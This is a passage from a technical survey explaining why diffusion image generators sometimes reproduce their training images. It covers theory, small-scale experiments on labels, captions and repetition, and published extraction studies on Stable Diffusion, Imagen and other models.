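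Doubling a network's width roughly halves the time it takes to go through each stage. Above a certain dataset size, a given network has too few parameters to fit the jagged part, so it doesn't memorize however long it trains.

These measurements come from networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained with plain gradient descent and no prompts. Most developers use a faster method, Adam. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages with Adam on synthetic data, in far fewer steps. Their theory also assumes independent examples, so it doesn't predict how long a network takes to memorize a picture that appears fifty times in the training data.

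### Networks that see only patches

Architecture can keep a network away from the copying solution too. Many image generators use convolutional layers, which compute each pixel from a small patch around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. The first property is locality and the second is translation equivariance. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under both restrictions. It is still a softmax, but each pixel $p$ has its own:

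$$m_\sigma(x)[p] = \sum_{q} w_q\, q_0, \qquad w_q \propto e^{-\|x_{p} - q\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x_p$ is the patch of the noisy image around pixel $p$, the sum runs over every patch $q$ in every training image, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of that patch. Distant pixels can end up matching patches from different training images, so the output is a mosaic of training patches. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the image.

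The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The optimal denoiser can return only one of the two. With patches of three by three pixels, the restricted denoiser can return any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it.

To test the theory, researchers gave the formula and trained convolutional networks the same starting noise and compared the finished images one by one. They first measured the patch size the networks effectively used, which starts large and shrinks below about five pixels toward the end of generation. On four standard datasets the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. The extra legs appear because parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently late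 in generation.

Many generators also have attention layers, which let each pixel draw on the whole image. Locality explains less in these networks, but it still predicts their outputs much better than pure copying does. For a network with attention, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, against 0.48 for the unrestricted optimal denoiser. Kamb and Ganguli didn't test large text-to-image models. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to diffusion models that generate discrete tokens, and reports that the effect fades when the dataset is small or the patches are large. Once a patch covers the whole image, the formula again matches whole training items.

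The theory doesn't include prompts, but we can add one by restricting the sum to patches from images that match it. If only one image matches, all the patches come from that image. A strictly equivariant network could still rearrange them, but a network that uses position would put each patch back where it came from and return the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli found that one of their networks, trained on faces, used position in this way.

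### One image for each caption

When a training caption is paired with only one picture, a network with a low enough training loss copies that picture. In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Gwangho Kim and Sungyoon Lee worked out which networks get the loss that low.

Kim and Lee treat a condition as more or less informative, depending on how much of the image it determines. Let $\varsigma$ be the variance that remains in the image once the condition is known, so that 1 means the condition reveals nothing and 0 means it fixes the image. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the training examples that the network leaves unfitted. It falls as the network gets wider relative to the dataset, and it doesn't depend on the condition. For large random-feature networks and large datasets, the training loss at noise strength $\sigma$ is approximately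 the average of

$$\frac{\rho\,\varsigma}{\sigma^2 + \rho\,\varsigma}$$

over the directions in which images vary. Only the product $\rho\varsigma$ matters, so an informative condition lowers the loss in the same way as a wider network does. Take $\sigma^2 = 0.02$ and a network that leaves a tenth of the examples unfitted. The loss is 0.83 if the condition reveals nothing and 0.2 if it leaves only 5% of the variance open. More informative conditions therefore bring on memorization at smaller widths.

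Kim and Lee tested this prediction on CelebA by training networks to enlarge tiny pictures of faces. The condition was the photograph averaged down to 8 by 8, 4 by 4 or 2 by 2 gray squares, and the network had to produce a 32 by 32 pixel version. All the networks trained for 200,000 steps on 32,768 photographs. They then gave each network the tiny versions of its training photographs and counted copies with the same one-third test that Bonnaire and colleagues used.

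| Condition | Width of network | Outputs that copy a training photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 16 | 12% |
| 8 by 8 | 32 | 91% |
| 8 by 8 | 64 | 99% |
| 4 by 4 | 32 | 19% |
| 2 by 2 | 32 | 0% |

The 2 by 2 condition did not always avoid copying. With a quarter as many photographs, 75% of its outputs were copies at width 64, and all were at width 128.

In this experiment each photograph came with its own tiny version, even at 2 by 2, so a unique condition was not enough to cause copying. This is probably because a 2 by 2 picture has only four gray values, so tens of thousands of such pictures lie close together, and a network that smooths across similar conditions will mix many faces. An 8 by 8 picture has 64 values, which leaves much more room between faces. If captions work the same way, thousands of similar captions protect "a T-shirt" from copying, but an odd caption with nothing near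 it can still lead to copying, even if it is short and vague.

However, an 8 by 8 picture of a face reveals much of the face. Kim and Lee show that in an idealized version of the enlargement task, the condition would make no difference if memorization were measured only on the part of the image that the condition leaves open. They measure the whole image because studies of copied pictures do. A few words of text determine almost none of the pixels, so one shouldn't expect the gap between 91% and 0% to carry over to detailed and vague prompts.

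### Accurate outputs that barely vary

Kim and Lee also gave the networks tiny versions of photographs that were not in the training set. Copies made up less than 0.2% of outputs in every setting except the widest network with the 2 by 2 condition, where they reached 1.9%. But the outputs became less varied as the networks grew. With 8,192 training photographs, the variance among outputs for the same unseen 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 picture fell by a factor of 10 to 100 from width 16 to width 128.

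At width 16, the network already returned a training photograph when given its 8 by 8 version. For an unseen 8 by 8 picture, it produced a new face that matched the picture, and nearly the same face with each new seed. With 2 by 2 pictures, the faces varied between seeds whether or not the picture came from a training photograph. Kim and Lee call the loss of variety "malign generalization", a play on benign overfitting, in which some models fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. In malign generalization, the average prediction improves with width while the spread around it disappears.

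When each caption has only one picture, the network is trained on that picture under many different draws of noise, and the correct answer is always the same. It can therefore reach a low loss by responding less to the noisy image and relying on the condition. In the random-feature model, this insensitivity to the noisy image carries over to conditions outside the training set. The seed affects the output only through the noisy image, so all seeds produce nearly the same output. In the limit of infinite width, the denoiser's prediction for an unseen condition matches that of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts one average image for each condition.

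Near-identical outputs don't prove copying. A network can return the same training photograph for every seed, or the same new face, depending on whether the condition was in its training data. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the outputs with the training images.

The mechanism may well operate in large models, but these results don't show how often. Kim and Lee fed the condition in as an extra image layer, while most text-to-image models bring in the caption through attention. The theory assumes that caption-image pairs are independent, which excludes duplicated images and captions built from a template. A small gray face also constrains its enlargement far more than the prompt "a T-shirt" constrains an image.

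### Why fitting a single rare example can pay

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that classifiers, which are programs that assign labels such as "bird" to pictures, must fit examples they have seen only once to reach the lowest possible error. Copying may therefore not be purely a fault of oversized networks and overlong training.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few groups are common and a long tail are rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many groups appear exactly once. Some of these examples come from groups that make up about $1/n$ of all cases, and fitting their labels also lets the model label the rest of those groups correctly. Others come from groups so rare that fitting them barely improves accuracy. One example isn't enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so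 the safest policy is to fit them all.

In the simplest version of the model, the expected error satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted}),$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a group that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common group is proportional to $1/i$. Each unfitted single example then adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error, and about 17% of the examples are single. A learner that fits none of them does worse than the best possible by around 7 percentage points, in a problem with ten classes where the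 best possible error is about 15%.

The result requires enough groups with frequencies near $1/n$. The learner must also be unable to infer a rare example's label from the rest of the data, and a correct answer on one member of a group must make correct answers on the others more likely. If labels can be wrong, the observed label must still be the most probable one.

Under Feldman's leave-one-out definition, a learner has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the full dataset and usually gets it wrong after training without that example. The definition concerns only the label, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes, so a classifier that has memorized "heron" for one photograph may store very little of the photograph itself.

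Feldman's argument is harder to apply to generators because it assumes that the correct label is the same throughout a group. This suits classifiers, since one heron photograph supplies the right answer for every similar heron. But "a man repairing an accordion" has many right answers, and the one training photograph supplies only one of them. The argument gives a generator good reason to learn from that photograph what an accordion looks like, but not to return the photograph on every try.

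Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, applied the argument to diffusion models and reached a narrower conclusion. Adding enough noise merges rare groups with common ones, so the long tail disappears. By their analysis, memorization is essential only at low noise, where the network fills in fine detail. At high noise, where the network determines the composition, it can avoid memorizing without much loss of quality.

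Shah and colleagues turned this into a training method. It adds noise once to each training image and trains the high-noise stages only on these fixed noisy versions, keeping the clean images for the low-noise stages. On a set of 300 face photographs, the method gave a better trade-off between image quality and copying than standard training. They conjecture that a path which avoids memorization at high noise will not end in a copy, even if the network has memorized the fine detail.

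## Experiments that vary the data and the labels

When a released model reproduces a training image, researchers can rarely tell why, because the image may have appeared many times in the training data, had an odd caption or been easy to memorize. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these factors, hold the others fixed and count the copies. Each result requires training several models, so most of these experiments use small datasets of low-resolution images.

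### How many images it takes to stop the copying

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on CelebA portraits. They shrank the portraits to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and gave the two networks in each pair sets with no picture in common. The sets ranged from 1 to 100,000 pictures, going up by factors of ten. They then started both networks from the same noise and compared the pictures they produced.

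With 100 pictures or fewer, each network returned a near-exact copy of a picture from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the output still resembled one training picture but had distorted patches. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't look like anything in either set. At that size, the networks also removed noise from unseen portraits as well as from their training portraits.

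This is strong evidence that an ordinary output need not depend on any particular example. If all 100,000 portraits were swapped for others, the same seed would usually still produce almost the same face. For some seeds, though, the two networks' outputs diverged about halfway through generation and showed different people in the end.

The amount of data two networks need before they agree also varies. Two smaller networks agreed after each trained on 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. Larger pictures required more data, although the amount grew more slowly than the picture size. None of these networks took a prompt, whereas a text-to-image model may have trained on 100,000 pictures that match one prompt and only one that matches another.

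Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, turned this threshold into a measure called effective model memorization (EMM). It is the largest number of training images at which a model still copies almost all the time:

$$\text{EMM} = \max\{N : \text{expected share of copies} \ge 1 - \zeta\}, \qquad \zeta = 0.1.$$

Gu and colleagues estimated the training set size at which the share of copies crosses 90%. They trained models on sets of increasing size and generated 10,000 images from each, counting copies with the one-third test on nearest neighbors that Bonnaire and colleagues later used. The 90% size depends on where the images come from, on the network and on the training procedure, and a change that raises it makes copying easier.

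The EMM was about 1,000 for 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images and 40,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual number. Copies made up 92% of outputs with 1,000 training images, 61% with 2,000 and 9% with 5,000. Shrinking the images to 8 by 8 pixels raised the EMM to about 8,000, and making the network two and a half times as wide raised it to about 5,000. Adding layers first raised the EMM and then lowered it. Mixing in more classes, or more breeds of dog, lowered the EMM only slightly.

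Weight decay, a training setting that pushes parameters toward zero, could stop the copying, but it made the images worse. With 2,000 training images, a strong setting cut the share of copies from 61% to 0.03% but more than tripled a standard score for how far the outputs fall short of real images.

Gu and colleagues found no copies when they trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, partly because their test misses copies of repeated images. It counts an output as a copy only if the output is closer to one training image than to any other, and a copy of an image that appears twice is equally close to both. CIFAR-10 does contain repeated images, and when Zhou and colleagues checked candidates by eye, they found that about 0.5% of a standard model's outputs were copies.

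An EMM also applies only to the length of training at which it was measured. Bonnaire and colleagues later found that copying starts later in training when the dataset is larger, so a longer run can lead the network to memorize a larger dataset, up to a limit set by its number of parameters.

### Labels that describe nothing

Gu and colleagues then conditioned the networks on each image's true class, such as "dog" or "truck", and copying increased. To test whether this was because the labels carried information about the images, they replaced the true classes with ten labels assigned at random. Copying stayed at about the same level, which ruled out that explanation.

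Increasing the number of labels led to more copying. With 5,000 images, about 10% of outputs were copies when there was a single label, and more than 90% were when there were 1,000 random labels. With 2,000 face photographs, the share rose from about 20% with one label to over 90% with 400. In both cases, the larger number of labels left about five images per label.

In the extreme case, every image gets a label of its own:

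| Training images | No labels | True class labels | One label per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 60.9% | 79.5% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 34.6% | 55.6% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 17.1% | 37.6% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 9.0% | 23.0% | 99.7% |

When a model was trained on all 50,000 images with unique labels, more than 65% of its outputs were copies within 12,000 passes through the data, while the same model trained without labels produced no copies.

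A label such as "number 31,407" is about as vague as a prompt can be, since any picture would satisfy it. The network still returns a stored training picture, because training paired that label with that picture alone. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that a vague prompt can collapse onto a single training example when few examples were paired with it.

The copy test compares each output with the whole training set, so it doesn't directly show that label 31,407 returned image 31,407 for every seed, though it is hard to see what else would produce copies nearly 100% of the time. A label shared by five images may return any of the five, so its outputs can be almost all copies even if it hasn't collapsed onto a single image.

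Copying depends on the total number of training images as well as the number per label. In the 5,000-image run with true labels, each class had 500 images, and the network copied only 23% of the time. A network trained on 1,000 unlabeled images copied 92% of the time. The labeled network copied less because all ten classes share the same parameters, and the network still has to fit 5,000 images.

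*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) credits Gu and colleagues with showing that uninformative conditions are a critical factor in memorization. Their results differ slightly from that claim, since ten random labels caused no more memorization than ten true ones. The claim also appears to conflict with Kim and Lee's face-enlargement test, in which more informative conditions led smaller networks to copy.

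The findings are consistent if what matters is how easily the network can distinguish between conditions. Gu and colleagues' networks learned a separate list of numbers for each label, so no two labels had to have similar lists, whereas Kim and Lee's coarsest thumbnails were hard to tell apart.

Gu and colleagues also tested text prompts by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on photographs from Imagenette, a dataset of ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. They captioned every photograph "a picture" in one version and added the object's name in another. With 400 photographs, 22% of outputs were copies when the caption was only "a picture" and 47% when it also named the object. With 1,000 photographs, the rates were 2.9% and 10.7%, and with 2,000 both were below 0.3%.

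With the smallest training set, the very broad prompt "A picture" returned a training photograph more than a fifth of the time. That set held 400 photographs, so the regurgitation was spread over many items. The effect of set size is also confounded with repetition. Every run used 400,000 images in total, so each photograph was shown 1,000 times in the smallest set and 200 times in the largest. When fine-tuning trained only a small add-on to the network and left the original parameters unchanged, the rate never went above 9%.

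### Training data that leave a mark without a copy

Copies are a crude signal, because a model can favor its training images without reproducing any of them. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Tim Kaiser and Markus Kollmann measured this by adding noise to training images and to validation images, which the network had never seen, and recording the squared error of the network's reconstructions. At each noise strength, they divided the validation error by the training error and subtracted one. The resulting gap is zero when the two errors are equal and 0.5 when the validation error is 50% larger.

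In standard models trained on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the gap appeared at intermediate noise and nearly vanished at very low and very high noise. It grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. After enough training, validation error started to rise while training error kept falling.

To explain the shape, Kaiser and Kollmann built a model simple enough to calculate exactly. They placed training points at equal distances around a circle in two dimensions, with a validation point halfway between each pair of neighbors. In place of a network they used a formula with an adjustable error $\delta$. It is the best possible denoiser for data in which each training point has become a small Gaussian cloud of width $\delta$:

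$$m_{\sigma,\delta}(x) = \frac{\delta^2 x + \sigma^2\, m_{\tilde\sigma}(x)}{\sigma^2 + \delta^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2.$$

Here $m_{\tilde\sigma}$ is the earlier optimal denoiser, evaluated as if the noise were somewhat stronger than it is. The error spreads the softmax weights over more training points, and the $\delta^2 x$ term leaves some of the noisy input in the answer. When $\delta = 0$, the formula reduces to the optimal denoiser and always copies a training point. With a larger $\delta$, its outputs follow a kernel density estimate with bandwidth $\delta$, so each one is a training point plus a random shift of about size $\delta$.

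The circle shows where the gap between training and validation error comes from. At high noise, the formula predicts the average of all the training points, which is equally wrong for training and validation points. At low noise, it changes its input very little, so the errors again match. At intermediate noise, it pulls each noisy point toward the nearest training point, which is wrong if the point started halfway to the next one. Adding training points or raising $\delta$ makes the gap smaller.

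Conditioning has the opposite effect to adding training points, because it leaves only the points that match the condition. To test this, Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a CIFAR-10 model several times with more and more classes, which they made by using a clustering algorithm to group similar-looking images. They showed each network 100 million images, or about 2,000 passes through the data. The gap widened as the number of classes rose. It widened most at fairly high noise, where a model determines the overall composition, and did not widen at low noise.

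The effect was weaker than on the circle. Kaiser and Kollmann attribute this to the classes not being independent, which agrees with the modest effect of true labels in Gu and colleagues' table. Kaiser and Kollmann measured reconstruction error and didn't count copies, so the wider gap doesn't show how often a narrow class would return a training image. Images in smaller clusters are also more alike, so their experiment can't separate the effect of having few examples from that of having a more informative label, as Gu and colleagues' random labels do.

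Experiments on 3D shapes support the same conclusion. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on 50,000 3D objects and checked whether the generated shapes lay closer to the training shapes than held-out shapes did. Copying increased with finer class labels and more detailed text prompts. It also increased with more varied objects, whereas Gu and colleagues had found that variety slightly reduced it. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues tested variety without labels, while Pu and colleagues' baseline model takes text. When the number of objects is fixed, more variety leaves fewer objects of each kind to match a prompt.

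### Whether memorized examples are outliers

If sparse coverage causes copying, one would expect the memorized examples to be oddities that sit far from everything else. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, tested this with a leave-one-out score, adapted from Feldman's definition for classifiers. For training example $x_i$ in dataset $D$, the score is

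$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid D) - \log P(x_i \mid D \text{ without } x_i),$$

where $P$ is the probability density that the trained model gives to the example, averaged over several training runs. A score of zero means that including the example made no difference to its own probability. A score of 10 means that the example is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable when the model has trained on it.

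Retraining once for every example would take too much computation, so van den Burg and Williams split the data at random into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one of the parts. They did this for ten different splits, so each example was left out of the training data for ten of the hundred models. The models were variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, and that can be used to estimate the probability of any picture.

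The median score on CIFAR-10 was 97, and the highest was about 900. A score of 97 corresponds to a factor of $e^{97}$, which comes to only about 3% per number when spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. For the same reason, scores on different datasets aren't comparable, and van den Burg and Williams leave open what should count as a high score.

The researchers called the 5% of examples with the highest memorization scores highly memorized. Among 162,770 CelebA portraits, pictures with a low probability were more likely to be in this group, but more than half of the group had probabilities within the middle 90% of values. One handwritten digit was a far outlier under models that hadn't trained on it, with a log probability of −178. Under models that had, its log probability was −97, about average for its digit.

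A kernel density estimate would do this too, since every example raises the estimated density around itself. The result shows that a trained model's probabilities are a poor guide to which examples are isolated, because training on an example can hide how unusual it was. It doesn't show that memorized examples have close neighbors. Finding isolated examples requires comparing them with the rest of the training data.

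On the handwritten digits, high scores also appeared before any gap opened between training loss and test loss. Lowering the learning rate removed that gap altogether, but scores still reached 80. A few examples can therefore have a very large effect on the model even when the average gap that Kaiser and Kollmann measure is small.

The scores were only weakly related to a nearest-neighbor test, which checks whether generated pictures are unusually close to a training picture. The probability a model gives an example may depend heavily on having trained on it, even if the model never outputs a copy, so the study provides only limited evidence about collapse. Researchers have since retrained diffusion models without chosen images and compared the generated pictures themselves.

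van den Burg and Williams deliberately left duplicates aside, and their score would mostly miss them. If an image has fifty copies, removing one leaves forty-nine, and its probability hardly changes. The one-third test has the same blind spot for a different reason. So two of the main instruments in this field pick up the copying of single items and overlook the copying of repeated ones, and their results can't tell us which kind is more common.

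### The same picture under one caption or twenty

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, varied repetition and captions together. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images, then generated 4,000 images per model using the training captions as prompts. They measured copying with a network built to recognize altered copies of pictures, scoring each output's similarity to its closest training image. They reported the 95th percentile of these scores so that the many new images wouldn't hide the few copies. Scores above 0.5 usually mean a strong visual likeness, although plain textures can also score that high. Unlike the one-third test, this measure works when the training set contains duplicates.

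One experiment on Imagenette compared four ways of captioning images. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image", higher with class names, and highest when a captioning program had described each image separately. These results match those of Gu and colleagues. But captions made of six random tokens, which were just as specific to one image, led to less copying than the real descriptions.

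This is probably because Somepalli and colleagues had frozen the text encoder, the part of the model that turns words into numbers. A network that can't adjust how it represents nonsense captions may have trouble telling them apart or linking them to pictures. When the researchers also trained the text encoder, copying rose with every kind of caption, especially the random and descriptive ones.

For the test of repetition they used 10,000 captioned images from the web, and made some of them five times as likely to come up in training. The similarity scores were:

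| Training data | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| No repetition | 0.638 |
| Some images repeated, always with the same caption | 0.663 |
| Some images repeated, with varied captions | 0.576 |
| No repetition, about twenty captions for every image | 0.420 |

Repeating images with the same caption increased copying only slightly. Repeating them with varied captions reduced copying to below the level with no repetition, and more repeats reduced it further.

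This result does not show that repetition is nearly harmless. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on 16 images at a time, so each of the 10,000 images came up an average of 160 times. Even the "unrepeated" images came up far more often than a typical image would in a web-scale run, so the models were already copying without the extra repeats.

The benefit of varied captions is harder to explain by density estimation. If a picture has twenty captions and each caption belongs to that picture alone, the optimal denoiser returns the picture for all twenty. Somepalli and colleagues compare a caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory, and suggest that a picture with several keys is harder to store. There are at least two other explanations. Each pairing of caption and picture gets only a twentieth of the training, and a captioning program's descriptions may be general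 enough to fit several pictures, so each caption would match more of them. The experiment doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

Image complexity also mattered. Among models trained without repeated images, the training images that outputs resembled most tended to be visually simple. The correlation between similarity and two measures of image complexity was about −0.3, which is modest but well beyond chance. A plain product photograph is therefore more likely to be reproduced than a photograph of a crowded street with the same caption and the same number of copies in the training data.

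### From fifty thousand images to two billion

The evidence that having few items per condition leads to copying is stronger than the evidence on repetition. Gu and colleagues raised the share of copies from zero to over 65% by changing only the labels, and the results with clustered classes and three-dimensional shapes agree. Among these experiments, only Somepalli and colleagues' varied repetition directly, and repetition increased copying only when the captions repeated too. An image repeated with one caption is also a case of few items per condition, since the duplicates count as a single item. On that view, the two causes differ mainly in how often the network sees the image-caption pair.

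Small experiments differ from web-scale training in how often the model sees each pair. Gu and colleagues needed up to 12,000 passes through 50,000 images, or 600 million viewings. The same number of passes through two billion images would take 24 trillion. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that even on CIFAR-10 it was difficult to find a setup in which a model first made good images and later copied its training images. Copying is easy to produce with few images but doesn't appear with many. The paper conjectures that for most practical datasets, the time needed to reach general memorization exceeds any reasonable training budget.

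If that is right, a unique caption should seldom be enough to cause memorization in a web-scale model, because the image and caption won't appear together often enough in training. Nearly every image in such a dataset has its own caption, so if that were enough, these models would copy nearly every image, and they don't. The thresholds from small experiments, such as 1,000 images or five images per label, therefore shouldn't be read as predictions for released models. They would also shift with image size and network size, since in Gu and colleagues' tests larger images were harder to memorize and wider networks memorized more.

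The prompts also differ from what a user might type. Gu and colleagues and Somepalli and colleagues generated images from the models' own training labels and captions. A prompt like "a T-shirt" probably doesn't match a training caption word for word, and the output depends on which captions the model treats as similar. None of these experiments tested this dependence using a deliberately vague prompt with a known, small number of matching training images.

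Duplicates in a dataset can make up for fewer training passes. Suppose a developer trains a model for five passes over a web-scale dataset. The model trains five times on a picture that occurs once, and 2,500 times on one that occurs 500 times with the same caption. The repeated picture is then in much the same position as the photographs in the small experiments, unlike the rest of the dataset.

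## Copies found in released image models

The small experiments suggest that large models mostly copy pictures that occur many times in their training data. If so, the copies found in released models should mostly be of such pictures. Stable Diffusion offers the best test because its training images came from LAION, a public collection that researchers could search for the originals. They first gave the model captions from its training data, and only later tried vague requests like those an ordinary user might type.

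### Replaying training captions

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated one image with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from each of 9,000 randomly chosen LAION captions. They compared every output with 12 million of the training images, using the same kind of copy-detection network as in their fine-tuning experiments. About 170 outputs, or 1.9%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and they saw a good deal of plain copying at those scores. Often the model had copied only part of a picture, such as the background. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption was its prompt.

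The figure of 1.9% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the 12 million images searched made up less than 0.6% of the training data, so the search missed copies of everything else, such as the model's reproduction of Munch's *The Scream*. It could be too high because LAION captions contain stock phrases that may make the model copy training images more often than ordinary wording does. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a description of some artwork, about 20% of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training data.

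In the data they searched, the pictures behind the close matches occurred 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 times for a randomly chosen picture. This suggests that repetition contributes to copying, but it doesn't show what share of the copied pictures were repeated, since a few pictures with hundreds of copies could produce the same average.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, to find near-duplicates among 160 million Stable Diffusion training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total. Different seeds normally give different images, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged outputs with the training images.

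Of the 107 confirmed near-copies, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person and 17% were products for sale. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data, though 100 copies is still less than one in a million of the images. The 107 near-copies can't be counted as 107 collapsed prompts, because a caption was flagged even if the same picture came up on only 2% of tries.

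Because a search limited to duplicated pictures can't show whether a model also copies isolated ones, Carlini and colleagues ran a second search. They scored each training picture by its average distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbors, measured with CLIP, and tried to extract the most isolated pictures. They also ran both searches on Imagen, a larger Google model that the public could not download.

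| Model | Pictures targeted | Number targeted | Number copied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Most duplicated | 350,000 | 107 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion | Most isolated | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | Most duplicated | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | Most isolated | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

The three isolated pictures that Imagen copied had no duplicates in its training data, so a large text-to-image model can copy a picture that occurs only once. Imagen copied duplicated pictures about four times as often as isolated ones, though three cases are too few for a reliable ratio. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion because it was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset. This fits the small experiments, in which copying increased with the size of the network and the number of times it was trained on each picture.

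Finding no copies of isolated pictures in Stable Diffusion's output is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model had copied them at the same rate as duplicated pictures, 10,000 attempts would have produced about three copies on average, and none about 5% of the time.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that a single step of Stable Diffusion gave a sharp picture for memorized prompts and a blur for most others, as the theory predicts. Because one step takes little compute, Webster could test the two million most duplicated captions this way, check the 30,000 most suspicious more closely, and compare the strongest candidates with the training images.

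Webster found that many copies were template copies, which reproduce a training picture except in one region. A carpet seller, for instance, might publish the same photograph of a room dozens of times with a different carpet color in each. Webster then ran the prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1 through other models, and counted the copies:

| Model | Developer removed duplicates | Copies of the caption's own picture | Copies of another picture | Template copies |
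|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

RealisticVision and OpenJourney are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1, and they inherited its copies. Exact copies nearly disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers removed near-duplicates before training. Webster's table lists four, though the text of the paper mentions none. This is good but not conclusive evidence that repetition caused most of the exact copying. The prompts came from a search of the older model, and a new search might have found copies that only the newer one produces. For Midjourney, Webster could enter only about 100 prompts by hand.

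Removing duplicates reduced the number of template copies by only about half. The developers' method compared whole images, so it treated one room shown with forty carpet colors as forty different images. Webster found that the templates had few duplicates by this measure, but probably very many if the varying part is ignored.

Repetition isn't sufficient for copying, either. Nearly a third of LAION's two billion images with English captions are near-duplicates, yet Webster confirmed only 153 copies in Stable Diffusion 1. Duplicates of the copied pictures shared a caption more often than duplicates of other heavily repeated pictures did. Likewise, in the fine-tuning experiments, repetition increased copying only when the caption was repeated along with the picture.

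### Product phrases that return stock photographs

All these searches used training captions, which many users would never type. Yarkoni and colleagues instead used short, generic product descriptions, which they chose without access to the training data.

Yarkoni and colleagues relied on the way print-on-demand shops make their product pictures. These shops sell the same T-shirt or phone case with thousands of designs, and their software pastes each design onto the same stock photograph. The web therefore contains many pictures that are identical outside the printed area. Their captions typically give the name of the design followed by the name of the product. Yarkoni and colleagues guessed that a model trained on these pictures and captions would link the product name to the stock photograph.

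They asked ChatGPT for a list of such shops and looked up the sites as they were in March 2021, shortly before the last web crawl that went into LAION. From the product categories they collected about 108 phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts" and "athletic shoes". They added one of six generic descriptions to each phrase ("Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" or "red") and generated 25 to 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper's total is 11,400 images, or about 106 per phrase. The full design would need at least 16,200, so some phrases must have received fewer prompts or seeds.

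To find templates, the researchers used a program that masked the printed area of each image and grouped images whose remaining parts were nearly identical. The masking often failed, so they also looked through the images themselves. They identified 67 templates, and 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one.

They then traced many of the templates to their sources, using Google's image search and the shops' own catalogs. "Floral iPhone Case" led to a picture on eBay, and "Abstract Art Shower Curtain" to one on Amazon. Some templates appeared only once among the outputs, so a test that looks only for repeated outputs would have missed them. The researchers recognized these because they knew the catalogs.

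The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" produced an image of a person whom the researchers found on the shop Redbubble and could identify by name. The earlier searches also recovered photographs of real people, but usually from prompts that named them. This prompt asked for a piece of clothing, so a user could easily assume the model had invented the person wearing it.

Yarkoni and colleagues could compare their prompt with the caption in the training data in two cases. In one, "Galaxy Print Universal Fit Car Seat Covers" returned a template whose caption advertised seat covers for horse lovers, with a slogan about wild hearts. The two texts share little more than "Car Seat Covers", so those few words were apparently enough for a vague prompt to bring back the photograph.

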